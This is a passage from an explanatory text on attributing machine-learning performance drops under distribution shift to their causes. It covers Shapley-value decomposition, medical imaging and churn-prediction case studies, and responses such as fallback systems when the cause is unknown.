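Cai and colleagues suggest a different remedy for each cause. For the first, a developer can give the harder training examples more weight. The second may call for new labels or additional features, and the third for data from group C. In their example, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland.

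The method needs labelled data from both settings and enough examples that are similar across the two. The second requirement is a problem for most error slices. Spotlight's slices, for example, are regions of the embedding space, so few examples outside a slice have embeddings similar to those inside it. One would have to compare the examples on other features, and the answer would depend on the features chosen.

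Zhang and colleagues can divide the drop in performance into more than three parts, but they need a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. For every combination of links in the graph, they compute how performance would change if only those links changed. Each link's share of the drop is its Shapley value, the average effect of changing that link over all the orders in which the links could change. The method assumes that the graph is correct and includes every relevant variable, that the links change independently, and that the old data cover every kind of case in the new data.

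One method attributes an increase in a model's error to possible causes. Researchers tested it on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the Midwest and applied to hospitals in the South. The researchers had removed many older patients from the training data, and the method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. Restoring older patients to the training data reduced the performance drop by 36.6%. This is encouraging, but they knew in advance that age was one of the causes.

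*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova et al., 2025) used the same approach to separate differences in labels from differences in images, with models that outlined brain lesions in scans from 53 patients with multiple sclerosis. When the annotator changed, the method attributed an average of 7.4% to labelling and 1.6% to the images. When the hospital changed, it attributed 2.6% to labelling and 6.5% to the images. The larger share went to the expected cause each time, but each average was smaller than its standard deviation, which ranged from 5.8 to 9.1 points. The researchers note that annotators may have labelled different sets of cases, so the two causes were not fully separate. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, a 2026 paper on tabular data, instead assumes that only a few features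 account for the change.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured what happens when the assumed cause is wrong. Their model predicts which customers will leave a music service. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a fault in the data pipeline replaces their activity with zeros, which does not. The researchers simulated both and estimated the model's performance without using the new labels. One estimate, importance weighting, assumes that the customers have changed. The other, optimal transport, assumes that only the records have. The average errors in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, were:

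| What changed | Assuming the score stays the same | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption held but did worse than assuming no change when that assumption failed. A developer who has only the final data cannot tell which explanation applies, so Leest and colleagues propose using records of what happened in the pipeline, such as a log of failed steps.

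### Acting without knowing the cause

Developers can sometimes act on an error slice without knowing its cause. Leest and colleagues point out that a reliable estimate of poor performance can justify switching to a fallback system or warning users. A hospital that knows its model is unreliable on side-view X-rays can send them to a radiologist while it investigates. It can also monitor these X-rays separately or collect more of them. Yu and colleagues' retraining results suggest that targeted collection can help even when the cause is uncertain.

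These measures still depend on correct labels. In the version of the waterbird example with 40 wrong labels, withholding the model would deprive people of predictions that were all correct.

They also need the link between the visible feature and the errors to hold wherever the model is used. If scarring causes the errors, and a second hospital has scarring in 10% of its side views and 80% of its frontal views, the model's accuracy there would be 91% on side views and 63% on frontal views. A rule carried over from the first hospital would then send the wrong X-rays to the radiologist.
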